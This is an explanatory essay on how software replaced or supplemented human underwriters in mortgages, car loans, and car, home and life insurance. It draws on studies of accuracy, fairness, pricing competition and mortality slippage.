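Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese small-business lender that let AI make all its decisions from 2021 to mid-2023. It then brought loan officers back because a legal limit on interest rates was causing the AI to refuse too many applicants. In 2024 the officers improved on the AI's recommendation for 52% of the loans they approved, but on average they reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount borrowed. This calculation doesn't include any losses they avoided by refusing bad applications.

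The officers added more when they used information about a borrower's suppliers, family support or lawsuits. They did worse when they knew the borrower personally, lagged behind colleagues on approvals, or were probably tired. A company might therefore get better decisions from the same staff by changing how they work. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when researchers encouraged them to question an AI's recommendations.

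*Rise of the Machines*, a randomized experiment on car loans by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, found that fully automated underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but the human underwriters did much worse on risky and complex ones. This counts against the view that people keep the difficult cases because they handle them better. A case can be difficult because it involves many numbers, which favors software, or because the file lacks important facts that a person may be able to find.

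### Shared data, banned variables and loyal customers

If all banks used the same test on the same data, someone who failed at one would fail at all of them, and having more banks would no longer make the average borrower worse. Shaffer calculated that, with 20 banks, a shared test that was right only 53% of the time would give the same rate of losses as independent tests that were right 90% of the time.

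Shaffer compares a market where every bank uses the shared test with one where none does, so the result doesn't show that a crude shared score can drive out skilled underwriters. A bank whose underwriters were 90% accurate could do very well if its rivals all used a score that was barely better than guessing, because those rivals would refuse many good applicants. The advantage of sharing was smaller in another of Shaffer's examples, which had more good applicants and smaller losses on bad ones. There, the shared test had to be almost 90% accurate to produce the same profits.

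A model by He, Huang and Parlatore describes competition between a specialist bank that gets to know its borrowers and a bank that relies on data. In the model, the data-reliant bank suffers less from the winner's curse when technology turns some of the specialist's personal knowledge into data that both banks can analyze. But the specialist often gains when technology only makes existing data more precise.

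Lenders outside a data-sharing network can also fall behind. Nguyen (2025), in *The Distributional Effects of Data Interoperability*, studied a network through which American mortgage lenders share customers' information. Members received more applications and had fewer defaults than other lenders.

A record of failed applications could help a lender with a weak model, because the lender would otherwise not know that a better-informed rival had refused someone. Siciliani and Eccles find in *Information disclosure and information acquisition in credit markets* that including such applications in credit registers can affect competition between lenders.

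A legal ban can protect a common price if it applies to every firm. If the rival in the opening example could identify safe borrowers only by a characteristic lenders can't legally use, it couldn't charge them only $3, and both lenders could keep charging everyone $6. Shaffer notes that US law bars lenders from basing decisions on characteristics such as race and gender, even where these would help predict losses.

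But firms may find other ways to sort customers. The half-cover insurance policy separated people without the insurer asking them anything. At the car lender, buyers who made only the minimum down payment were much worse risks than those who paid more, so raising the minimum removed some bad risks without a score.

The pressure also weakens when customers don't compare offers. If only a fifth of the safe applicants in the opening example looked for a better price, the first lender would lose 44 cents on every $100 instead of $4. It could then raise its price to about $6.50 and survive, as long as the increase didn't lead many more safe applicants to look elsewhere.

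Lenders with weaker models may survive even when customers do shop around. Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat (2025), in *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data*, found that initially identical lenders can end up with different levels of screening ability and serve different parts of the market. More competition can also reduce spending on models. A model costs about the same to build however many loans a lender makes, so a lender that loses customers to new rivals has to spread that cost over fewer loans. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Competition and Selection in Credit Markets* summarizes research that fits this explanation. It found that where many car-loan borrowers were risky, more competitive markets had higher prices.

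### When better sorting helps nobody overall

In Rothschild and Stiglitz's insurance market, identifying low-risk customers would help those customers and harm no one. The result can differ if everyone was already borrowing at the same price. Suppose both lenders in the opening example buy perfect models, at a cost of 50 cents for every $100 they lend. Competition pushes the price to $2.50 for safe borrowers and $10.50 for risky ones. If the same people borrow the same amounts, the average price rises from $6 to $6.50. Safe borrowers gain $3.50, risky borrowers lose $4.50, and the lenders make no more than they did without models.

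Neither lender can save the 50 cents by giving up its model. If one went back to charging everyone $6, the other would keep the safe borrowers at $2.50, and the first would attract the risky ones and lose $4 on every $100 it lent them.

Sorting has benefits if it changes who borrows. Safe people who thought $6 too expensive may now take out a loan, and some risky people may avoid a debt they couldn't have repaid. The car lender's scores probably did some of both, since safe customers bought better cars and fewer risky ones bought on credit and then defaulted. But Dosis and Lashkarbolookie (2025) show that when a technology company becomes better at judging borrowers, competing banks may respond by demanding collateral, which is costly, so the market as a whole may be no better off.

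## How automated underwriting took over mortgages and consumer loans

The car lender that began scoring its applicants in 2001 was late to do so. A credit score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to repay, based on their borrowing record. Lenders had used scores for some kinds of consumer credit for several decades, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003), but scoring became common in mortgage lending only from about 1993.

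FICO, the best-known American credit score, dates from 1989. According to a Duke University history of underwriting, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac then still chose which mortgages to buy partly by what the industry called knock-out rules. Each rule set a limit on one measure, such as the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The two companies could reject a loan that broke one limit, however strong the rest of the application.

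### Two programs with different rules

A wave of refinancing in 1992 and 1993 showed how hard it was to add underwriters quickly. Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003), in *Automated Underwriting*, recall that borrowers struggled to reach a lender by phone and that approved loans took an average of two months to close. All three worked for Freddie Mac, which began testing a program called Loan Prospector with a few lenders in early 1994 and released it to the public in 1995. Fannie Mae released its own program, Desktop Underwriter, at about the same time.

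Lenders' staff used the two programs in much the same way, sending in an application and soon getting an answer. In American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors*, one mortgage executive put the wait at four minutes. But the programs applied different rules at first. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, explain that Loan Prospector used statistical estimates from the start, while early versions of Desktop Underwriter mainly automated Fannie Mae's existing manual guidelines. Fannie Mae switched to rules much like Freddie Mac's in about 1997.

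Suppose a household earned $6,000 a month before tax and would owe $2,700 a month, or 45% of its income, in debt payments, including the new mortgage. The manual guidelines usually limited debt payments to 36% of income, or $2,160 for this household, though underwriters had some discretion. Early versions of Desktop Underwriter would normally have applied the same limit. Loan Prospector could accept the household if it had an excellent credit record, a large down payment or plenty of savings. In 1996 the Washington Post described cases in which Loan Prospector had accepted debt payments of up to 72% of income.

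Loan Prospector rated most ordinary loans either "accept" or "caution". Freddie Mac might still buy a "caution" loan, but only after a person had underwritten it. Much like Countrywide's CLUES, the program could therefore clear a loan for sale but not make the final decision to refuse one.

### What the adoption figures count

Lenders were slow to adopt the programs. In the first half of 1997, less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either one. A Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in November 1995, and lenders also had to pay for equipment and training. One large lender told a trade magazine that it loved the program but found it "still not cost-effective". Use rose sharply in 1998, when another refinancing boom left lenders short of underwriters. The table uses figures from the two companies' annual reports.

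| Year | Fannie Mae's purchases processed by Desktop Underwriter | Freddie Mac's purchases processed by Loan Prospector |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 9% | 22% |
| 1998 | 22% | 36% |
| 1999 | 39% | 50% |
| 2000 | 56% | 56% |
| 2001 | 59% | 62% |
| 2002 | 60% | 60% |

Software also underwrote some of the remaining 40%. From the late 1990s, both companies let some large lenders use other software, so Johnson and Tzur-Ilan think the table understates automation.

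By 2002, about two thirds of all American home mortgages went through Loan Prospector, Desktop Underwriter or a lender's own system, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting*. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also give two thirds for 2023, but their figure covers only Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems, so the match doesn't show that automation stopped growing in 2002. Neither figure means that two thirds of loans involved no human judgment, since a lender might run a loan through the software and then have a person underwrite it.

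Most estimates of the savings came from the companies that supplied the software. Fannie Mae reported that lenders who dealt directly with borrowers saved about $1,300 a loan by using automated underwriting when the customer applied, according to Inman News' *Lenders reap tech paybacks* (2002).

To measure the time saved, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared the first lenders to use each program with similar lenders that used neither. The early users closed loans only three to four days sooner. They also refused applications sooner, by 11 days with Loan Prospector and six with Desktop Underwriter. Assessing the borrower's risk was apparently a small part of completing a mortgage.

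### Separating the software from the new standards

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's main study, for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, uses the difference between the two programs as a natural experiment. Nine lenders started with Loan Prospector and 17 with Desktop Underwriter. Both groups automated at the same time, but only the Loan Prospector group also got new lending standards. If that group's lending then changed more than the other's, automation alone couldn't explain the difference.

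Lenders might have picked Loan Prospector because they already wanted to lend more, so the researchers repeated the analysis using the best predictor of a lender's choice, which of the two companies it had been selling its loans to, in place of the choice itself. The results hardly changed. The researchers also compared loans to people with similar incomes in the same ZIP code and year.

Loans larger than 2.5 times the borrower's income had made up 22% of lending, and that share rose by about 2 percentage points more at lenders using Loan Prospector than at other lenders. The average loan grew by about 5% of the borrower's yearly income. For a household earning $50,000, that is an extra $2,500 on a loan of about $100,000. The increase was similar for richer and poorer borrowers. It was close to zero for loans that other rules still constrained, such as those sold to Fannie Mae or insured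 by the government, so the new standards were probably the cause.

House prices rose as well. In places where the early Loan Prospector lenders had a market share 4.4 percentage points higher in 1993, prices were about 1.8% higher by 1996. Prices in these places had not been rising faster before. The researchers found no significant effect from early use of Desktop Underwriter, so the larger loans rather than the faster processing seem to have raised prices.

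Extending these results to later adopters, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan calculate that the two systems could account for a 16% rise in American house prices from 1993 to 2005. This estimate is much less certain than the local results because it assumes that later adopters had the same effect as the first ones, and that interest rates didn't rise as the whole country borrowed more. Foote and colleagues concluded that the technology had no material effect on prices, partly because prices had not risen faster in lower-income areas. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that borrowing grew at all income levels, so the technology could have raised prices without raising them faster in those areas.

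The study also found that house prices in different counties moved together slightly more when their lenders all used Loan Prospector. Underwriters at a hundred lenders make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but if those lenders all use one program, an error in its rules affects all of them at once.

### Whether the software judged better

In a 2002 study for Freddie Mac, Gates, Perry and Zorn compared the software with human underwriters on about 1,000 loans. Underwriters at one large lender had assessed the loans by hand in 1993 and 1994, under a program for lower-income borrowers. The researchers ran the files through the 1995 version of Loan Prospector and checked which borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind by 2001. Gates and colleagues reproduce the results in their 2003 paper. In the table, 1.00 is the average rate of serious delinquency.

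| Underwriters' rating | Software's rating | Share of loans | Relative delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| Caution | Accept | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| Accept | Caution | 27.5% | 1.75 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 |

When the software and the underwriters disagreed, the software was right far more often. With the rows combined, the loans the underwriters accepted had a delinquency rate of 1.03 and those they doubted had a rate of 0.96, so their ratings were almost useless for predicting which of these borrowers would fall behind.

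The test was somewhat unfair to the underwriters because it included only loans the lender had made, so they got no credit for any bad applications they had refused. Freddie Mac also had an interest in the result. Still, neither problem alone would easily explain a gap this large.

The 2000 version of the software accepted 87% of the same loans, while the 1995 version accepted 45% and the underwriters 52%. Gates and colleagues present rising approvals as a benefit of better prediction. But the loans accepted by the 2000 version had a delinquency rate of 0.70, more than three times the 0.21 for those accepted by the 1995 version. Freddie Mac had evidently decided to take more risk, whether or not its predictions had also improved. Greater risk-taking may also explain some of the increase in its test on applications from 2002, in which the 1995 version would have accepted 52% of low- and moderate-income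 households and the 2002 version accepted 83%.

### Two buyers and a private standard

No law made lenders use either program, but almost all major lenders accepted Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's standards, according to Duke University. The two companies had long published their manual guidelines, which any underwriter could follow, but Freddie Mac kept Loan Prospector's formula secret.

An experienced underwriter might study the file of the household with debt payments of 45% of its income and correctly conclude that it will repay. The manual guidelines would still usually prevent the lender from selling that loan to Freddie Mac. A rival that ran the same application through Loan Prospector could get an "accept", sell the loan and use the money to make another. The first lender would lose the customer even though its underwriter's judgment was as good as Loan Prospector's.

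Freddie Mac's terms therefore worked somewhat like the Order Protection Rule in the stock market, which protected a price only if a computer could accept it. In both cases, a firm could keep its people, but their decisions no longer had the same standing as a machine's. Unlike that rule, the mortgage standard came from two companies with their own commercial interests. Neither would accept an approval from the other's program, so a lender that wanted to compare their terms on a loan had to pay for both programs.

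There is also good evidence that ordinary competition played a part. Some lenders ran every application through one of the programs, including loans they planned to keep, and had people review only those it didn't accept. Countrywide was using CLUES before Loan Prospector's public release. American Banker reported that the programs then gave small lenders tools that only the largest had previously had.

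Lenders would probably have automated most routine mortgage decisions even without Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, because hiring enough underwriters for each refinancing boom was expensive. The two mortgage buyers had more influence over which software lenders used and how similar their decisions became than over whether they automated. Mortgages are therefore weaker evidence about free competition than car loans, where lenders chose their own systems and no pair of buyers set the terms.

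### Automated approval before the 2008 crisis

Clifford Rossi, who had managed risk at both companies, argued in American Banker that the crisis had its roots in automated underwriting. In Rossi's account, the industry began by letting software judge borrowers' credit and gradually raised the amount of risk it would accept. It then replaced some full house appraisals with statistical estimates. Finally, it stopped fully checking some borrowers' income and savings, reasoning that their credit and the value of the house made up for it. Mortgages from different lenders were nearly identical, so lenders competed on speed and convenience, and each check they dropped made the process faster.

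This is one insider's opinion, but other evidence supports parts of it. In the late 1990s, a Fannie Mae vice president told American Banker that lenders confirmed the borrower's job verbally for a fifth to a quarter of new loans. The old method had always required a pay slip or tax form. Before the crisis, Credit Slips warned that the software's recommendations were invalid if the information entered was false, and that mortgage fraud was rising.

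Lenders had stopped using people to predict whether a borrower would repay and to check whether the income on the form was real. The software predicted repayment better than people did in Freddie Mac's test, but a program that took the income as given could not replace the check. The crisis is better evidence about the loss of that check than about the change in how lenders predicted repayment. A lender that sold its loans had less reason to pay for checking, because the buyer would bear most of the loss unless it could make the lender take the loan back. In the example of the invented lender, this corresponds to a small *L*, the lender's own loss from a mistake.

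Human underwriters approved many of the riskiest mortgages, so the crisis was not simply a case of software failing where people would have succeeded. Lenders to people with poor credit at first showed little interest in the two programs, and Credit Slips reported that underwriters still typically assessed such loans by hand about ten years after Loan Prospector appeared. Foote and colleagues suggest that the technology helped the boom grow by making it easier for borrowers and lenders to act on their own optimism about house prices.

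### Underwriters against software in car loans

The best direct comparison comes from *Rise of the Machines*, the car-loan experiment in which software earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters. Starting in 2013, a large American lender randomly assigned each application to either the software or a human underwriter. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans, mostly to people with poor credit.

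Part of the software's advantage came from pricing. It charged interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher than the underwriters did, yet fewer of its loans defaulted. It also ended up with about as many loans, so the higher rates don't seem to have lost the lender much business.

Part of the underwriters' problem was how the lender paid them. Car dealers sent each application to several lenders and chose the best offer. The underwriters earned commission, so they had reason to offer low rates even when a loan was risky. The lender also restricted risky borrowers from borrowing more than 125% of the car's value, and underwriters approved an unusually large number of loans just below that limit. Among loans just below the limit, those underwritten by the software were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years than those underwritten by people. A lender could reduce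 this problem by changing how it pays underwriters, without replacing them.

But incentives don't fully explain the software's advantage, because it was also larger on loans whose outcomes were hard to predict. Toward the end of the period, the lender's managers sent more applications to the software. They had measured both methods on their own customers and no regulator had told them which to use, so their choice is stronger evidence that competition displaced human underwriters than anything from the mortgage market. The experiment didn't test how well people would review the software's decisions, however, because it assigned each application to either a person or the software.

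### Whether software treats borrowers more fairly

Freddie Mac hoped that automated underwriting would also reduce discrimination, since a program that doesn't know an applicant's race can't deliberately treat people differently because of it. Bartlett and colleagues found in 2019 that lenders using algorithms discriminated less against Black and Hispanic mortgage borrowers than face-to-face lenders did, but still charged those borrowers higher interest rates. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, cites a 2024 study by Howell and colleagues that also found less discrimination when lenders automated.

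A program can still produce unequal results without using race. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) compared older statistical models of mortgage default with machine learning models. The machine learning models predicted default more accurately, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the change. A more flexible model can find patterns in income, debts and savings that lower some people's estimated risk and raise others', and those patterns differ between groups.

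Results also depend on the program. *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores and Judgmental Review* (Collins, Harvey and Nigro, 2002) studied one bank's own scoring model and found that applying it strictly would have meant refusing more low- and moderate-income applicants. Credit Slips pointed out that the systems of the time ignored rent and utility payments, so they could do little for someone who had always paid the rent but never borrowed. An underwriter could ask that person for rent receipts, but a lender could also add rent records to its model, which would remove this reason for keeping the underwriter.

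### Lenders that kept their underwriters

Many car lenders still pay people to make decisions that software could make. Khoei used loan records that lenders must file with the SEC. These records show whether a person or a program underwrote each loan.

| Underwriting of car loans | Lenders |
|---|---|
| Almost entirely automated | Capital One, CarMax, Ford Credit, Hyundai Capital and others |
| Both automated and human | Ally, Toyota, GM Financial, Nissan, Volkswagen and others |
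| Entirely human | Fifth Third Bank |

The car makers' lending arms serve similar customers, yet Nissan's used human underwriters for more than half its loans while Ford's used them for almost none. The share of automated loans hardly changed between 2018 and 2022. If competition quickly drove out every lender that kept human underwriters, these differences should have narrowed.

At a typical lender, software first approves, rejects or refers each application. It refers applications that fall outside its limits or have missing or inconsistent information, such as an address that doesn't match the applicant's Social security number. The software makes no decision on these applications, so an analyst decides them, without seeing exactly why they were referred. The analyst may call the dealer to clear up a discrepancy, question an income that looks too high for the applicant's job, or approve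 the loan only with a larger down payment or a cheaper car.

Khoei tested whether human underwriters handled the pandemic better than software did. At Nissan, the share of loans decided by software jumped by 16 percentage points at a credit score of 720, and Volkswagen had similar jumps at 660 and 700. Borrowers just above and just below these scores were much alike, so Khoei could compare human and automated decisions. Before the pandemic, the two methods performed about equally. Afterward, automated loans were more likely to default within three years, by an estimated 14.3 percentage points.

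That estimate is probably much too large to apply generally, because only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Crossing a cutoff changed the method for only about one loan in twelve, so Khoei calculated the estimate from a much smaller difference between borrowers on either side of the cutoffs. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. After the pandemic began, lenders that had automated everything also did worse than lenders that used both methods. Underwriters had responded to the crisis by approving smaller and shorter loans, while the models were trained on data from years when fewer people suddenly lost their jobs.

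Underwriters may therefore be worth paying for as insurance. Suppose they cost a lender an extra $20 a loan, do no better than software in normal years, and save $200 a loan in a crisis year. They pay for themselves if a crisis comes at least once every ten years. A lender can't easily wait for a crisis to hire them. In Khoei's study, lenders that used both methods shifted only slightly more loans to human underwriters during the pandemic, because the ones they had were already busy and hiring took time.

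Competition makes this insurance hard to keep, because a rival without underwriters can charge $20 less in every normal year. The lending arms of car makers may face less of that pressure, since they also exist to help sell cars. Khoei suggests that their close ties with dealers give them another reason to keep human underwriters, who can consider what a dealer knows about a customer.

Software can also increasingly use information that only people used to have. In the trade-credit experiment by Costello and colleagues, people's adjustments had no measurable benefit for private firms that used social media, probably because the software could already process what those firms had posted.

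## How insurers automated car, home and life underwriting

Car insurers had less human judgment to replace than mortgage lenders did. Long before computers, a clerk could work out a driver's premium by looking up age, car and address in the tables of a printed manual. Software took over the arithmetic and then let insurers use far more tables. Home insurers automated mostly to avoid sending inspectors, and life insurers did so to stop losing customers who wouldn't wait weeks for a medical test.

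### What goes into a car insurance price

Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, summarize the pricing rules of American car insurers in one formula:

*price* = base rate × driver × vehicle × location × tier × coverage + loading

The driver factor accounts for things like age, and the tier reflects past accidents, traffic violations and financial trouble such as unpaid debts. The loading covers overheads and profit.

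Suppose the base rate for six months is $400, and the insurer multiplies it by 1.2 for a young driver, 0.9 for the car, 1.1 for a busy town, 0.8 for a clean record and 1.25 for extra coverage. Adding a loading of $60 brings the price to $535. If the same driver had a bad record, with a tier factor of 1.5 instead of 0.8, the price would be $951. The insurer can calculate both prices without anyone forming an opinion of the driver.

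Accident records alone are a poor guide to risk, because the average driver in Jin and Vasserman's data made a liability claim only about once in ten years. Suppose half of an insurer's drivers have a 5% chance of a claim in any six months and the other half have a 10% chance. About 74% of the safer drivers and 53% of the riskier ones will go three years without a claim. So if a driver has a clean three-year record, the chance that they are in the riskier half falls only from 50% to 42%.

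In the 1990s, insurers wanted information that builds up faster than accidents do, so they began using scores calculated from credit records, which contain something new every month. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, found in 2007 that these scores predicted claims and that Black and Hispanic customers were more likely than others to have low scores.

### Progressive and GEICO

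Progressive, an American insurer, was early to use credit records and data on how people drive. Ajit Jain, who runs Berkshire Hathaway's insurance businesses, admitted to shareholders in 2021 that Berkshire's GEICO, a large rival of Progressive, had been late to use driving data. The table, based on the companies' annual reports, shows their combined ratios, which are claims and expenses as a share of premiums. An insurer loses money on its policies when the ratio is above 100%. Progressive's figures include some business other than car insurance.

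| Year | GEICO | Progressive |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 105% | 96% |
| 2023 | 91% | 95% |
| 2024 | 82% | 89% |

Repair costs and used-car prices had jumped by 2022, which hurt insurers whatever pricing models they used, so GEICO's loss that year wasn't necessarily caused by a rival picking out the safer customers, as can happen to lenders. GEICO then raised prices, cut its advertising and earned more than Progressive on each dollar of premiums. But it lost almost a fifth of its policies over 2022 and 2023, and Progressive overtook it as the country's second-largest car insurer. An insurer with less information can evidently survive by charging more and shrinking, though these figures can't separate the effect of Progressive's pricing from everything else that changed.

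### Safer driving or safer drivers

Jin and Vasserman had better data on the effect of tracking drivers. They studied the industry's first major monitoring program, run by a large, unnamed insurer. Their records covered more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug a device into their car for up to six months to record mileage, night driving, speed and hard braking. Drivers got an average of 4.6% off for joining, and a further discount or surcharge at renewal, depending on how they had driven.

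In the first six months, monitored drivers made about 14 fewer liability claims per 1,000 than similar drivers without the device. People may drive more carefully when monitored, or careful people may be more willing to have a device, much as low-risk customers in Rothschild and Stiglitz's market reveal themselves by the policy they choose. To separate the two explanations, the researchers tracked the same drivers' claims after the device was removed. Their claims rose by about 9 per 1,000 relative to those of drivers who had never had one. More careful driving therefore explained 9 of the 14 fewer claims, or 64%, and careful drivers' greater willingness to have the device explained the other 5.

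Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring made these drivers 30% safer, after allowing for the weeks when the device wasn't in the car. Zhu (2017) also found that drivers improved after joining such a program. The effect would probably be smaller for everyone else, since people who expect to drive better when monitored have more reason to volunteer.

The driving scores still predicted claims after monitoring ended. The fifth of drivers with the best scores went on to make 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and the fifth with the worst scores made 40% more. The insurer kept the scores to itself, so a rival quoting for the same people couldn't tell the two groups apart.

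In the three Midwestern states that Jin and Vasserman examined most closely, no other insurer offered monitoring until the second half of 2016. On the selection argument, those rivals should have struggled, but only 10 to 20% of new customers completed the program, so the insurer never identified most of the safe drivers. The average driver disliked monitoring as much as losing $93. Drivers were also slow to shop around, and missed out on an average of $284 a year by not switching to a better offer. In one state, average quotes for the same popular level of cover ranged from $279 to $568 for six months. With gaps that wide, a slightly worse model doesn't quickly hurt an insurer.

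The program was worth about $13 a year per driver to the insurer and its customers together, or 1.7% of premiums. Nearly two thirds of that gain came from fewer accidents. Human underwriters and credit scores don't produce that kind of gain because they only estimate how someone already drives.

Monitoring has since become common. Nine of the ten largest US insurers offer it, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*, and a few insurers require it. Insurers have also obtained driving data without asking the driver. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) describes how General Motors sold its customers' driving data to two brokers, who turned it into risk scores for insurers. Some drivers then paid more or couldn't get insurance. General Motors' settlement with the FTC bars it from selling individual customers' data for five years.

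### Home insurance without an inspector

A home insurer has to judge both the condition of a house and the chance that a storm or fire will hit it. Inspectors could judge the condition, but nobody could judge the chance of a disaster well from experience, because an underwriter sees very few hurricanes in a career and the next one may take a different path.

Catastrophe models simulate thousands of years of storms, earthquakes or fires, estimate the damage each would do to a particular building, and average the cost. They spread quickly after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when losses far beyond what insurers had planned for put several out of business. Suppose a model simulates 10,000 years and a storm damages a certain house in 50 of them. If the average damage is $80,000 with a sound roof and $120,000 with a worn one, the expected cost is $400 or $600 a year, so the insurer wants to know the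 roof's condition.

Home insurers used to send someone to inspect the house. Many now buy aerial or satellite images, and software rates the roof and picks out overhanging trees, junk in the yard or an undeclared swimming pool. The insurer may use the rating to set a price, demand repairs or refuse to renew the policy. Insurers can also check every house each year, which would be far too expensive with inspectors.

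Homeowners have complained that insurers relied on old pictures, or mistook stains and shadows for damage. Even fairly accurate software will produce many such disputes, because most roofs are sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 houses have worn roofs (all the figures here are invented). The software flags 90 of them, along with 45 of the 900 sound roofs, so a third of the 135 homeowners who get a warning have sound roofs.

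An inspector could catch these mistakes for $150 a visit, or $20,250 for all the flagged houses. If the insurer makes $100 a year on a sound house, wrongly dropping all 45 costs it only $4,500 a year, so it won't send the inspector. But if each of those homeowners has to pay $500 more elsewhere, together they lose $22,500. The inspections would be worth paying for if the insurer counted the homeowners' losses as well as its own. Letting homeowners send in their own photographs would be a much cheaper way to correct errors, and the people with the most to lose would start the review.

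Better information can raise insurers' profits. *Soft rates and big risks reshape the US P and C market*, from the consultancy BCG, calls scale and precise underwriting decisive in home insurance, where the combined ratio in 2025 was 88%, the best since 2006. But a single good year may owe as much to price rises and luck with the weather as to software.

### Life insurance without the blood test

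In traditional life insurance underwriting, an applicant has a physical examination, gives blood and urine samples, and waits while the insurer collects doctors' notes. This can take up to a few months, according to *Accelerated Underwriting* by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators work together. Accelerated underwriting, which dates from about 2012, skips the examination and samples for applicants who qualify. The insurer instead checks prescription histories, driving records, medical claims and a shared industry database. If those show a problem, the applicant usually has to go through the traditional process.

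The *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025), by the reinsurer Gen Re, covered 30 American insurers. The typical decision took 7 days with accelerated underwriting and 22 without it. Among their top three goals, 52% of the insurers named speed and 41% named sales, but only 24% named lower costs.

Skipping the tests makes underwriting less accurate. Actuaries measure the effect as mortality slippage, the percentage increase in expected deaths that results from skipping tests. If an insurer would expect 100 deaths in a group of policyholders with full underwriting and 112 with accelerated underwriting, slippage is 12%.

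Insurers estimate slippage by checking a random sample of applications more thoroughly, because their accelerated customers are mostly young and too few have died to measure it directly. In a random holdout, an applicant who qualified to skip the tests has to take them anyway before getting an offer. In a post-issue audit, the insurer examines the customer's medical records after approving the policy.

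*Accelerated Underwriting* (Seeman and Herzog, 2024) combined more than 33,000 checks of accelerated decisions from 30 programs. In 81% of cases, a fuller examination put the customer in the same risk class. The errors in the rest implied slippage of 12% in the holdouts and 15% in the audits. Of the tobacco users the checks identified, 40% hadn't admitted their use. The holdouts may understate the problem, because some applicants become more honest, or withdraw, when they learn they will be tested.

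*Hidden assumptions behind insurance mortality slippage estimates*, from another reinsurer, RGA, reports that the largest part of slippage typically comes from people whom full underwriting would have refused. Different reasonable assumptions about how long those people will live can produce very different estimates. The Society of Actuaries adds that claims may become more volatile when insurers give up the tests behind decades of comparable data, and that an average would not show this.

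### When skipping the tests pays

Hu and Kocisak (2026), in *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting*, give the example of a 35-year-old man who buys $250,000 of cover for 20 years. Suppose the insurer puts him in its best class when full underwriting would have called him standard, and the mistake adds $69 to the expected cost of claims in today's money. An insurer that saved $100 on tests would still be better off, despite charging him the wrong price.

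They treat slippage differently if faster decisions also bring in customers. It then works like the cost of a sales promotion, which is worth paying as long as the extra policies are profitable. Both effects fit into one condition. Skipping the tests pays if

*A*(*m* − *sD*) > *Fm* − *T*

where *A* is the number of policies sold without tests and *F* the number sold with them. The profit on a policy before testing costs is *m*, its expected claims are *D*, slippage is *s*, and *T* is the total bill for tests.

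In Gen Re's survey, 63% of applicants approved after full underwriting ended up with a policy, compared with 78% of those approved through an accelerated process that still involved an underwriter. At those rates, an insurer that approves 1,000 applicants would sell 630 policies with tests or 780 without. Suppose each policy has expected claims of $1,200 and earns $400 after claims but before testing costs, and tests cost $100 per applicant. (These dollar amounts are invented.) The insurer then makes $152,000 with tests. The table shows what it makes without them.

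| Slippage | If sales stay at 630 | If sales rise to 780 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | $161,000 | $200,000 |
| 15% | $139,000 | $172,000 |
| 20% | $101,000 | $125,000 |

The insurer can accept slippage of about 13% if it sells no more policies than before, and about 17% if it sells 780. One of Seeman and Herzog's two estimates is below 13% and the other is above it, so in this example the case for skipping tests depends largely on sales. The survey's figures probably overstate the increase in sales, because accelerated applicants tend to be healthier and so less likely to get an unexpectedly high price.

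Although an insurer that stops testing risks attracting people with something to hide and losing healthy ones to rivals that still test, those rivals have to pay for the tests. At 12% slippage, a rival that tests everyone saves $144 in claims on each policy but spends $159 on tests for each one it sells, so it has no cost advantage to pass on to healthy customers. Healthy people also dislike needles and delay, so speed attracts them as well as the unhealthy.

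For a policy ten times as large, the tests would save $1,440 in claims and still cost about $159. An insurer that tested could then undercut one that didn't. This helps explain why insurers cap the size of policies they sell this way, and why some set lower caps for older people. Insurers have raised the caps, though, partly to keep up with each other, and Munich Re's *2024 AUW Survey Results* put the average cap at $2.5 million. There are also signs of the selection problem, as slippage has risen over time, possibly because more applicants have learned that they can avoid a test.

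### How many life policies no person decides

Accelerated underwriting often still involves an underwriter, who reads data instead of laboratory results. Gen Re's 2025 survey reports what share of applications made in 2024 involved one.

| Process | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Eligible for a fully automated decision | 12% |
| Eligible for accelerated underwriting, with an underwriter | 47% |
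| Traditional underwriting | 41% |

These figures are shares of applications, not of policies issued, and software may not decide every eligible application. The survey also leaves out simplified policies, for which insurers ask a few health questions and accept or refuse people automatically, so automation is more common in life insurance as a whole. Munich Re, also a reinsurer, found in late 2024 that the average rate of accelerated underwriting without human review was 11%.

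The share doesn't seem to be growing much. A speaker in Munich Re's *EHR insights with MIB* said instant offers were stuck at around 12%. InsuranceNewsNet's *Munich RE says electronic health records ‘underutilized,’ but hopes to change that* cites another Munich Re survey that put the rate without human review at about 20%, though perhaps for a different group of insurers. More data hasn't always reduced human work, because medical records reveal conditions that disqualify some applicants from the faster process. Some insurers may also limit accelerated offers to control slippage.

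The insurers in Munich Re's 2024 survey predicted that software alone would underwrite 49% of their business by 2030. Munich Re's 2026 essay *The future of underwriting* predicts that underwriters will work alongside software, handling ambiguous cases and overseeing the models. Munich Re has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells underwriting services, but as a reinsurer it also pays some of the claims if automation goes wrong.

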